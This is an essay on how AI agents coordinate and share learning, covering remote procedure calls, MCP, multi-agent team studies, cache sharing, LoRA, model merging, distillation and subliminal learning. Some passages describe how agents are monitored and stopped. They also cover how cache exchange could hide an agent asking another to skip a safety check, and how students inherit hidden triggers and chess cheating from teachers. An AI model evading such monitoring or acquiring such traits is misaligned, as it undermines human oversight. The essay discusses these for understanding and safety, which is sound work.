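Human organisations also grow by adding minds that remain separate. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and 30,000 people form about 450 million. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by dividing into teams under managers. If each manager has eight people below them, a company of 30,000 needs about five steps from the bottom to the top, and every summary passed up the chain loses details. The programmer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the existing staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers.

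An operator can start a thousand instances of a model in minutes, and each starts with everything stored in the weights. This removes the delay of hiring and most of the teaching, but not the need to divide the work and combine the results. Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million pairs, just as thirty thousand people do, so they also need something like teams and managers.

Amdahl's law applies to companies as well as to chips. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code once took 80% of a team's time and reviewing it took 20%, a machine that wrote code instantly would make the team only five times as fast. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, 100 people do the work of 10,000. That hundredfold increase would be possible only if the tasks people still did at their old speed made up no more than 1% of the original work.

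Other programs already do most of the checking of Anthropic's agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system checks for problems that develop slowly or across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to people. If the number of agents and the number of flagged transcripts both doubled, and people still reviewed 50 cases a week, they would see one in 4,000 flagged transcripts instead of one in 2,000.

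## What machines and people can communicate across a distance

A data centre is useful only if programs on different machines can request work from one another. Most do this with remote procedure calls, which hide as much of the network as possible from the programmer.

### One call, step by step

Programmers divide a long program into procedures, each of which does one job. A program calls a procedure by name and gives it inputs. In *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, Birrell and Nelson (1984) described how they made such calls work between computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Until then, they wrote, only a select group of communication experts had been able to build programs that worked together over a network.

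Suppose a shop's program needs a server to add 8% tax to a price of $50:

1. The program calls a function named "add tax" with the arguments 50 and 8, just as it would call a function on its own machine.
2. A small piece of code called a stub, which stands in for the real function, packs the function's name and the arguments into a message.
3. Communication software sends the message, and sends it again if no acknowledgement arrives. The part of the program that made the call waits.
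4. A matching stub on the server unpacks the message and calls the real function, which works out that the total is 54.
5. The server's stub packs the 54 into a reply and sends it back.
6. The first stub unpacks the reply and passes the 54 to the program, which continues.

A tool wrote both stubs from a list of the functions and the kinds of data they accepted. To find a server, the software looked up its name in a shared database. If several servers offered the same function, the software could try them in turn, starting with the closest. Because the program depended on a service's name rather than a particular machine, operators could replace the machine without rewriting the program.

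Each message also carried a call number, which let the server discard the second copy if the network delivered the same message twice. If a program received an answer, the function had run exactly once.

In Birrell and Nelson's measurements, a remote call with no arguments typically took 1,097 microseconds, about 120 times as long as the same call within one machine. The messages spent only about 131 microseconds on the network. The software at both ends took up most of the remaining time preparing and handling the messages.

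### How a payment can happen twice

Birrell and Nelson wanted remote calls to behave as much like local ones as possible. Engineers at Sun Microsystems argued in 1994 that programmers who relied on this resemblance would build fragile systems. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1997), a reprint of their argument, estimates that remote calls take 10,000 to 100,000 times longer than local ones, but treats delay as the least fundamental difference. Programs also often pass the address of some data in memory instead of the data itself, and that address is useless on another machine. The hardest problem is partial failure. When something breaks inside one computer, either everything that was working together stops or the operating system can determine what went wrong. On a network, one machine can fail while the others carry on, and no central program can determine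 what happened, so the other machines can't tell a broken cable from a broken server at the other end of it.

Suppose the shop's program asks a bank's server to pay a supplier $80, and no answer comes. There are three possibilities:

- The request never reached the bank, so the supplier has no money.
- The bank's server crashed, either before or after it made the payment.
- The bank made the payment, but the reply got lost on the way back.

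If the program gives up, the supplier may never get paid, but if it tries again, the supplier may get $160. Birrell and Nelson's system had the same limit, because an error meant that the function had run either once or not at all, without showing which. The system used call numbers to discard duplicates sent by the network software, but a program that tried again made a new call with a new number.

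Waldo and colleagues describe a programmer who gets tired of such errors and makes the program repeat each request until it succeeds. The errors stop, but some jobs now run two, three or four times. A more reliable server doesn't help, because it can't distinguish a repeated request from a new one. The two sides have to agree on a format in which each job has its own identifier. In the payment example, the shop would label the payment "invoice 4417" and use the same label for every attempt. The bank would record the label and make the payment in a single step that either happens completely or not at all. If the label arrived again, the bank would return the earlier result without paying again.

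Repeating a request can do harm even when it seems safe. Suppose a program asks a server to delete the name "Anna" from a list, and the server deletes it, but the reply is lost. Another user then adds a different Anna. The first program, having received no reply, repeats its request, and the server deletes the new Anna's name.

The same uncertainty affects anyone who tries to stop a system spread over many machines. An operator who sends a stop command to 1,000 servers and gets 998 confirmations can't tell whether the other two have stopped. Repeating the command is safe, since stopping twice has the same effect as stopping once, but the repeat won't get through a broken link. Engineers can instead make each server stop by itself unless it regularly receives new permission, for example every minute. A lost message then stops a healthy server instead of leaving an unwanted one running. This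 works only if nobody has tampered with the software that checks for permission.

### How long Google's calls take

*A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) measured the calls behind Google services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. The study covered more than 10,000 functions, and some of the analysis used 722 billion calls from a single day.

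For 90% of the functions, a typical call took at least 10.7 milliseconds. For half of all the functions, the slowest 1% of calls took at least 225 milliseconds. Among the slowest 5% of functions, even the quickest calls took 166 milliseconds or more, and the slowest calls took over five seconds. But programs call the fast functions far more often. The 100 fastest functions received 40% of all calls, while the 1,000 slowest received 1.1% of the calls and took up 89% of the total time.

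On average, sending messages, handling them and waiting in queues took only 2% of a call's time. The server spent the rest doing the job or waiting for other servers to do parts of it. A faster network would therefore barely speed up the average call, but it would matter more for the slowest calls, where network delays and queues took up a much larger share of the time. The longest round trip between Google's data centres takes about 200 milliseconds, and engineers can do little to shorten it because signals can't travel faster than light.

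One call can set off many others. Half of the functions typically caused no more than 13 further calls, but most functions occasionally caused over a thousand. If a job needs 100 calls and each has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

So a delay that is rare for a single call becomes normal for a large job that has to wait for all of them.

### How AI agents use remote calls

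A language model only produces text, so an AI agent needs other software to carry out its requests. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, developers first gave a model a separate connection for each purpose, such as sending a calculation to the mathematics program MATLAB. With 10 kinds of agent and 50 tools, developers might need 500 connections. If everyone follows one protocol, a shared set of rules for messages, they need only 60, one for each agent and each tool.

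The most widely used protocol of this kind is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, so it no longer belongs to a single AI company.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the printer's latest invoice. The software around the model requests a list of tools from an accounting server, which returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it needs. The software adds this list to the model's input, and the model writes a request to use the "pay invoice" tool for invoice 4417. The software sends the request as a remote procedure call and adds the server's response to the conversation so the model can decide what to do next.

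In Birrell and Nelson's system, a programmer decided in advance which function to call, whereas an agent decides while it is working, after reading a description that may be vague, wrong or deliberately misleading. But the model can't reach the accounting server by itself, so the software in between can refuse the payment, record it or ask the user to approve it. This makes tool calls a convenient place to put limits on an agent, provided it has no other way to act on outside systems.

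MCP doesn't prevent the double payment. It numbers each request so that the software can match the answer to it, but a retry gets a new number, so the accounting server still has to check whether invoice 4417 has already been paid. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this is only a hint under the protocol, since the server's developer may be careless or dishonest. An agent that retries after an error message could make the same mistake as the programmer in Waldo and colleagues' story.

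### How fast people communicate

People usually start to answer about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops talking, which is as long as Google's slowest round trip. People and machines differ much more in how long they take to convey a message.

*Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) reports that speech conveys information at a similar rate across 17 languages, averaging about 39 bits per second. The study recorded speakers of each language reading the same short texts in translation. Some languages, such as Japanese, have simple syllables that people say quickly. Others, such as Vietnamese, have a greater variety of syllables, so each carries more information, but people say them more slowly. For example, roughly eight syllables a second at five bits each and five a second at eight bits each both come to 40 bits per second.

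Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole carries only about 10 bits per second. An excellent typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. They find similar rates for other skills. In one competition, a player looked at a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so the player took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second.

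Speech looks four times as fast as typing mainly because the two studies measure information differently. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it. The rest of the sentence and the subject of the conversation also help a listener guess the next syllable. By the measure used for typing, English speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12 bits per second.

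Brain–computer interfaces have not yet beaten these rates. Card and colleagues reported in 2025 on a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had left his speech very hard to understand. Surgeons had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech, and software turned their recordings into words as he tried to talk. He used the system at home for about two years, averaging 56 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the typing measure. Another team had reached 78 words a minute in 2023, but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse.

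| Channel | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | about 39 | How unpredictable each syllable is, given the one before |
| Typing and other skilled behaviour | about 10 | How unpredictable a person's choices are, given the wider context |
| Speech interface in the brain | about 5 | Words produced, at one bit per character |
| Network link in a data centre | 10,000,000,000 | Every bit sent, even if the receiver could have guessed it |

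Millidge hopes that brain interfaces that carry more information in both directions would let people keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister expect that even a perfect interface would carry only about 10 bits per second, because the brain makes choices no faster than that, so a telephone would work just as well. Their figure comes from behaviour, though, and electrodes can also record brain activity that a person never turns into a decision. Such recordings might be valuable to a doctor, but whether they would help someone direct an AI system is much less clear, because that person still has to decide what they want it to do.

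### Why a few bits can be enough

The information in a message depends on how likely the receiver thought it was:

information in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

Suppose a nurse stands beside a tray of eight surgical instruments. If the surgeon is equally likely to ask for any of them, the request carries log₂ 8, or 3, bits of information. If the nurse is already seven-eighths sure that it will be the scalpel, the word "scalpel" carries only about 0.2 bits. The nurse knows from years of training how to hand over the right instrument, the right way round and at the right moment, so the surgeon doesn't have to explain.

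Shared knowledge lets machines, like people, communicate in short messages. Two instances of the same model share all their weights, which gives them far more common background than any two people have, so a one-line message can start a long and detailed piece of work. But agents that divide a job still have to tell each other what they have read and done, which takes time and computation.

### Do teams of agents work better?

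Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when dividing a job helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator gave out the work and combined the results.
- In a decentralised team, every agent discussed the task with every other.
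- A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let some agents talk directly.

The researchers tested these arrangements with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all. The agents had the same instructions and tools throughout, and the researchers matched the amount of computing so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as about +81%.

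| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to run a computer system, independent teams did 1.7% better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Averaged over all tasks and teams, teams did only 0.3% worse than a single agent.

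The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these one after another and often didn't look widely enough. In the game, each step depended on the last. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up computing that they needed for planning.

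Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent scored above about 45%, adding agents usually made the results worse, because there was less to gain and the coordination overhead stayed the same. Depending on the arrangement, a team needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers tested each combination of model and team on only 20 software-fixing problems. A centralised team scored 50.6% and the single agent scored 52.2%, a difference of two or three problems out of 160. The game result is much more convincing because all four kinds of team did far worse than the single agent.

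Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates of how much extra work the agents' mistakes caused. A team's failure rate was generally only 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. Still, the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests that a coordinator that checks the work stops some mistakes from spreading.

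The researchers used these results to build a formula for predicting which arrangement would suit a new task. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. So it is more useful for choosing an arrangement than for predicting how well that arrangement will do.

The newest models in the main experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The researchers found that similar arrangements worked best with more recent models. If single agents now score above 45% on many of these tasks, teams should help less with them, though people also give newer agents harder jobs. The teams had at most four agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about a company running thousands.

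*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at larger teams that built web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose again. The total rose throughout, because the drop per agent was too small to offset the added agents. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 80,000 each, the total would still rise from 400,000 to 640,000. These figures measure token use, so they don't show that a team of eight writes the best software.

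Neither experiment varied the speed of the connection between agents. But a faster network would hardly have helped the teams that did badly in the game, because they lost by dividing a job that one agent could do better alone. Faster communication improves joint work only if the agents have something useful to tell each other and enough computing power to write and read it.

### Sending internal states instead of text

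AI agents usually exchange text, which uses very little of the network's capacity. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed a small model that took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message to another model. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, the model sent about 240 bits per second. That is 24 times as fast as an excellent typist, but a 10-gigabit link could carry about 40 million times as much.

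Fu and colleagues tried to let models share their internal numbers directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model stores these lists in a cache and uses them to choose each new word. They hold more information than the words themselves, because the numbers for a word also depend on the text before it. For example, "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

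The researchers first checked that a better cache could improve a model's answers. The model answered 58.4% of the questions correctly without examples, and 63.4% when worked examples came before each question. The researchers then deleted the numbers for the examples from the cache and kept only those for the question. The model still got 62.3% right, so most of the benefit came from how the examples had changed the numbers stored for the question.

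But one model can't simply use another's cache. Even two models from the same family, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, stored the same text as very different numbers. The researchers therefore trained a small network, called a fuser, to translate between them:

new cache = receiver's own cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The fuser adds to the receiver's numbers without replacing them, and it learns which layers to leave unchanged. Both models keep their original weights. The researchers trained fusers on 500,000 examples and had to match up the two models' tokens and layers, because models divide text differently and may have different numbers of layers.

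In tests on multiple-choice questions, this method was about 3.1–5.4% more accurate than sending text, and on average 2.5 times as fast. In the timed example, exchanging text took 1.6 seconds and using the cache took less than half a second. Nearly all the time saved came from not having to write the message.

The gain in accuracy is modest, and each fuser works for only one pair of models in one direction. Ten different models would need up to 90 fusers, and developers would have to train new ones when they changed a model. Identical copies don't need fusers, because they store text in the same way and can reuse each other's caches directly. The brain–computer interfaces above are much cruder translators, since they turn one person's brain activity into words and don't pass it on to another brain.

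Fu and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion weights and timed them on a single chip, so they didn't measure transfer between distant machines. A cache is much larger than the text it comes from. If a model stores 100,000 16-bit numbers for each token, the cache for a 1,000-token document is 1.6 billion bits. Sending it takes 0.16 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, but 27 seconds over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. Sending the text over the same home connection would take less than a thousandth of a second. Sending caches therefore suits models in the same data centre better than models on opposite sides of the world.

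Replacing text would also make agents harder to supervise. The columnist in Communications of the ACM wondered whether ordinary language is precise enough for machines to work together, but saw an advantage in text, which people could read to find errors. A supervisor can read 80 tokens of text and see that one agent has asked another to skip a safety check. The same request in a cache would be spread over millions of numbers. A developer could also require the agents to send a written summary, but could not easily confirm that it included everything the cache had passed on.

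## How well does learned information copy?

Exchanging messages doesn't change either agent's weights. An operator can permanently pass on what a model has learned by copying all its weights or by giving another system the same files of code and instructions. Both methods make exact copies. An operator can also add one model's weight changes to a different model, or train a second model to imitate the first, but these methods usually lose some of what the first model learned.

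### Copying every weight

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 8 bits. The file is 8 × 10¹² bits long, and a link that carries 100 gigabits per second can send it in

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 80 seconds

At 39 bits per second, the rate at which people convey information in speech, reading it out would take about 6,500 years.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the bits in a file are not units of knowledge. Developers often round a model's weights from 8 bits to 4, which halves the file but usually makes the model only slightly worse. A very small file can also greatly change what a model can do. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With them, a Qwen2.5 model scored 91% on a test of school maths problems. A person could convey 26 bytes, or 208 bits, in about five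 seconds of speech. The 13 numbers work only because the model had already learned a lot of maths from its original training data, so they mostly change how it uses what it knows.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information a model takes in when it learns by trial and error. In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. If the model learns one bit from each attempt, namely whether its answer was right, it learns about 320,000 bits over the training run. Large models have about a terabit of weights, which is millions of times as much.

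The listener would also learn nothing from the 6,500 years, because a brain can't load weights. It makes more sense to compare how long each receiver takes to become able to do the job. If a surgeon trains for 15 years, the model's 80 seconds is about six million times faster, compared with 2.6 billion times in the first calculation. This speed applies only to copies, because the developer spent months training the first model.

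### Code and written skills

A file of weights is useless without a program that defines how the layers connect and how to divide text into tokens. This program is also easy to copy exactly, as are an agent's instructions for a particular job. Since October 2025 Anthropic has let users give its models "skills", which are folders of written instructions and small programs. The model first reads only a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task requires it.

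Suppose an accountant writes a skill for preparing a company's monthly report. It contains two pages of instructions and a program that adds up the payments in each category. A colleague in another office copies the folder in less than a second, and a checksum confirms that every character is the same. The skill may still fail there for several reasons:

- The program expects a column called "amount", but the other office has a newer version of the accounting software, which calls it "net amount".
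- The instructions tell the agent to draw a chart with a tool that the other office hasn't installed.
- The agent has no permission to read the payroll records.
- The instructions say to flag "unusual payments", and the other office uses a different model, which flags three times as many.

Programmers already handle the first two problems by listing the versions and tools a program needs or packing them all into a single file. The last is harder to prevent because the instructions are in ordinary language, which each model interprets differently.

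Permissions help control agents that share skills (written instructions for a task), because copying a skill doesn't copy access to the data it needs. An agent with a copied payroll skill still can't read the payroll unless the accounting server gives it permission. This protection fails if someone has written a password into the instructions. A supervisor can also read and correct a skill, which is hard to do with a model's weights. Written skills are the only copying method here that works for people as well as machines, since a person can follow the same instructions without an agent.

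### Adding one model's changes to another

When a developer releases a new version of a model, everyone who has fine-tuned the old version normally has to repeat the work. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried to avoid this by saving the changes and adding them to the new version:

Δ = fine-tuned weights − base weights

new model = new base weights + Δ

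The first line is the difference vector Δ, a list with one number for every weight. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in Δ is +0.03. If the same weight is 0.48 in the new version, adding Δ makes it 0.51. This takes one addition per weight and no further training.

The researchers tested the method on Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1, each with 8 billion weights. Meta had released each model in a base version, which only continues text, and an "Instruct" version, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers calculated Δ from the two versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to the Llama 3.1 base.

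| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With Δ from Llama 3.0 | Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| School maths | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Competition maths | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Difficult science questions | 21.9% | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| General knowledge | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% |

The transfer gave the new model all of the improvement in following instructions but only about a third of the improvement in competition maths, and its general knowledge got slightly worse. Much of the missing maths improvement was probably never in Δ, because Llama 3.0 Instruct scored only 28.8% on the competition problems. When the researchers did the reverse transfer, adding Llama 3.1's Δ to the older base, the resulting model scored 44.7%.

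Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 16,700 examples in Turkish, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 30.8% to 43.2%. Adding the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised that model's score from 27.7% to the same 43.2%. The method didn't help with Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at it than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are close relatives. To find out how close two models have to be, the researchers took five snapshots of another model, OLMo 2, at different points in its training. The first three came from a long first stage on general web text, and the last two from a short second stage on better and more specialised data. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 maths examples and then added its Δ to the others. The final snapshot got these scores on school maths:

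| Changes added to the final snapshot | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Δ from early in the first stage | 19.6% |
| Δ from the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| Δ from the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| Δ from the middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

Changes from a near relative worked as well as the model's own fine-tuning, while changes from a distant one ruined most of what it could do. The researchers conclude that transfer works best between models that are linearly connected, which means that any mixture

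(1 − t) × first model's weights + t × second model's weights

also works well, for every t between 0 and 1. Two networks with their cat and dog units swapped, for example, don't meet this condition.

The receiving model also has to be good enough to use the changes. The earliest snapshot scored 13.2%, and adding the best changes from another snapshot raised that to only 19.0%, while fine-tuning it directly raised it to 45.1%.

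Fine-tuning easily repairs the damage. When the final snapshot was fine-tuned after adding the worst-matched changes, it scored about 78.7%, slightly higher than with fine-tuning alone. Part of that difference may come from using the maths examples twice, once to make Δ and once to fine-tune the snapshot.

A developer could use this method to carry safety training over to each new version with little compute, but the method carries over harmful changes just as well. The fall in general knowledge also shows that some abilities can get worse while others improve, so the developer would have to test the new model as thoroughly as one it had trained from the start.

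### Small files of changes

A full difference vector is as long as the model itself. In 2021, Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, introduced a way to make it much shorter. A layer's weights form a table, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires the changes to that table to be the product of two thin tables, B and A:

new weights = W₀ + B × A

Training leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adjusts only B and A, which together make up the adapter. In the smallest case, B is a single column and A a single row. If B is (1, 2, 3) from top to bottom and A is (4, 5, 6), then

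B × A = [4 5 6; 8 10 12; 12 15 18]

Six stored numbers determine nine changes, but every row of changes has to be a multiple of the same row. Adding columns to B and rows to A relaxes this restriction. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the adapter's rank.

The saving is much greater for large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have

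8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, to new tasks by training small rank-4 updates to some of its weight matrices. This cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would send the full file in 28 seconds and the small one in about three thousandths of a second, provided the receiver already had GPT-3. A company with 100 specialised versions would store about 354 gigabytes, including one shared copy of GPT-3, instead of 35,000.

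According to Thinking Machines Lab, adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized sets of examples, but learning slows on larger sets once the adapter reaches its capacity. For learning by trial and error, even an adapter of rank 1, the smallest size, is enough to match full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 has about 3 million numbers, more than enough to store the 320,000 bits of information in the lab's maths experiment.

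### Why combined adapters interfere

People can load two adapters into the same model by adding both to its weights. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) explains why this may go wrong. If x is the input to a layer, the layer's output becomes

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Suppose the first adapter is for medical letters and the second is for contracts. On a medical letter, the last term should be zero, which requires A₂x to be zero. But nothing in the second adapter's training on contracts made A₂x zero for medical letters. If the second adapter responds to formal language and the medical letter is formal, it will change the answer. The paper's remedy is to restrict each adapter before training so that it hardly responds to the other tasks' inputs.

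*Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) suggests that adapters are harder to combine than fully fine-tuned models because each adapter can change the model in only a few directions, and different tasks tend to compete for the same ones. Two adapters may also make the same change. If both raise a weight by 0.2 to make answers more polite, adding them together raises it by 0.4, which may be too much.

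In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for Llama 3.1, for maths, code, medicine and general language. Adding the adapters' changes in full lowered the model's score on school maths from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. Adding half of each change brought maths back to 70.5% but programming only to 56.1%. The maths adapter didn't improve the school maths score even on its own.

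They also checked a random sample of 80 public adapters. Only 7.5% were made for the model they were labelled for and changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. In one experiment, including an adapter trained on Llama 3.0 in a merge for Llama 3.1 roughly doubled the damage to maths performance.

Aharon and colleagues blame this on the mismatch between versions, but Lin and colleagues moved changes from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 with good results. The faulty adapter's changes were also almost three times as large as those of the largest of the four sound adapters, and it had to share the model with other adapters. Either factor may have caused some of the harm.

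Combining more models that people have trained for their own purposes doesn't help much either. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, used six methods to merge 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Only the oldest and simplest method, which adds up the changes from fine-tuning, reliably beat the base model, and the gain was generally less than 1%.

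Choosing adapters for each question seems to work better than adding them all together. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that, for each input, gives the most relevant adapters the most influence and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its results suggest that interference is not a major problem with this method. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge forecasts models built from interchangeable modules, and for now choosing adapters fits that forecast better than combining them all.

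Merging can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that conflicts between adapters in a model's last layers can bring back dormant reasoning text. A company that tests two adapters separately therefore still has to test them together. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of adapters, so approving only a few would be wise.

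### Training one model to imitate another

One model's weight changes can be added to another model only if the two have the same layout. Distillation also works when the layouts differ, because the student model learns only from what the teacher model produces. The simplest way is to have the teacher write many answers and train the student on the text. The student learns more from each word if it also gets the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternative words.

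Suppose both models have to complete "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. A common measure of the gap is the sum, over all the possible words, of

teacher's probability × log₂(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

In this example, the gap is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. When the student's probabilities reach 0.8 and 0.2, the gap is about 0.05 bits.

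A student model trained only on its teacher's answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every word. The student therefore gets feedback on each word, rather than the single score at the end that it would get when learning by trial and error.

In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with trial and error, starting from the same model with 8 billion weights. Trial and error took 17,920 hours of accelerator time and reached 67.6% on a competition maths test, while distillation reached 74.4% in about 1,800 hours. The larger models used as teachers scored over 80%, so the smaller model did not acquire all of their ability. The saving in computation also depends on someone having already trained a larger model.

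### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may pick up more from its teacher than the text seems to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
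3. A program removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats much more often than before. In the original experiments, this happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

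An example with a single weight shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's number output is 2w and its liking for cats is 3w, where w is 1.0. The instruction about cats acts as if it had raised w to 1.2, so the teacher's number output is 2.4 and its liking for cats is 3.6. A student that starts with w at 1.0 has to raise it to 1.2 to learn to output 2.4, which also raises its liking for cats to 3.6. In a model with a different origin, numbers might depend on one weight and cats on another, so learning the numbers wouldn't change its liking for cats. Real models have billions of weights and the link is much weaker, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that fine-tuning on the numbers shifted the student's internal activity in nearly the same direction as the instruction had shifted the teacher's.

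Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile side effect of LoRA. In their experiments, it was strongest at a middle LoRA rank, which varied by animal, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Qwen model named wolves in 50% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

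Other experiments contradict the claim about LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when researchers induced a trait by directly changing the teacher's internal activity, it also passed to students trained on all their weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got the same result with a small model called Pythia. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a common origin. For each pair of models, they trained many students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. The teachers in the comparison group had no such preference.

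| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance would rarely produce this many of these students, even when the models differ in design. A common origin therefore isn't necessary for the effect but makes it far stronger. These models had only about 160 million to a billion weights, so the figures may differ for larger ones.

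Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. For some models, slight differences in how often the teacher uses each number are therefore enough to pass on a preference for an animal.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a love of cats from one copy of a model to another.

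- They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.
- They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, which had trained only on numbers, did so 23.5% of the time, and never for men's names.
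- They made a third teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before the training.

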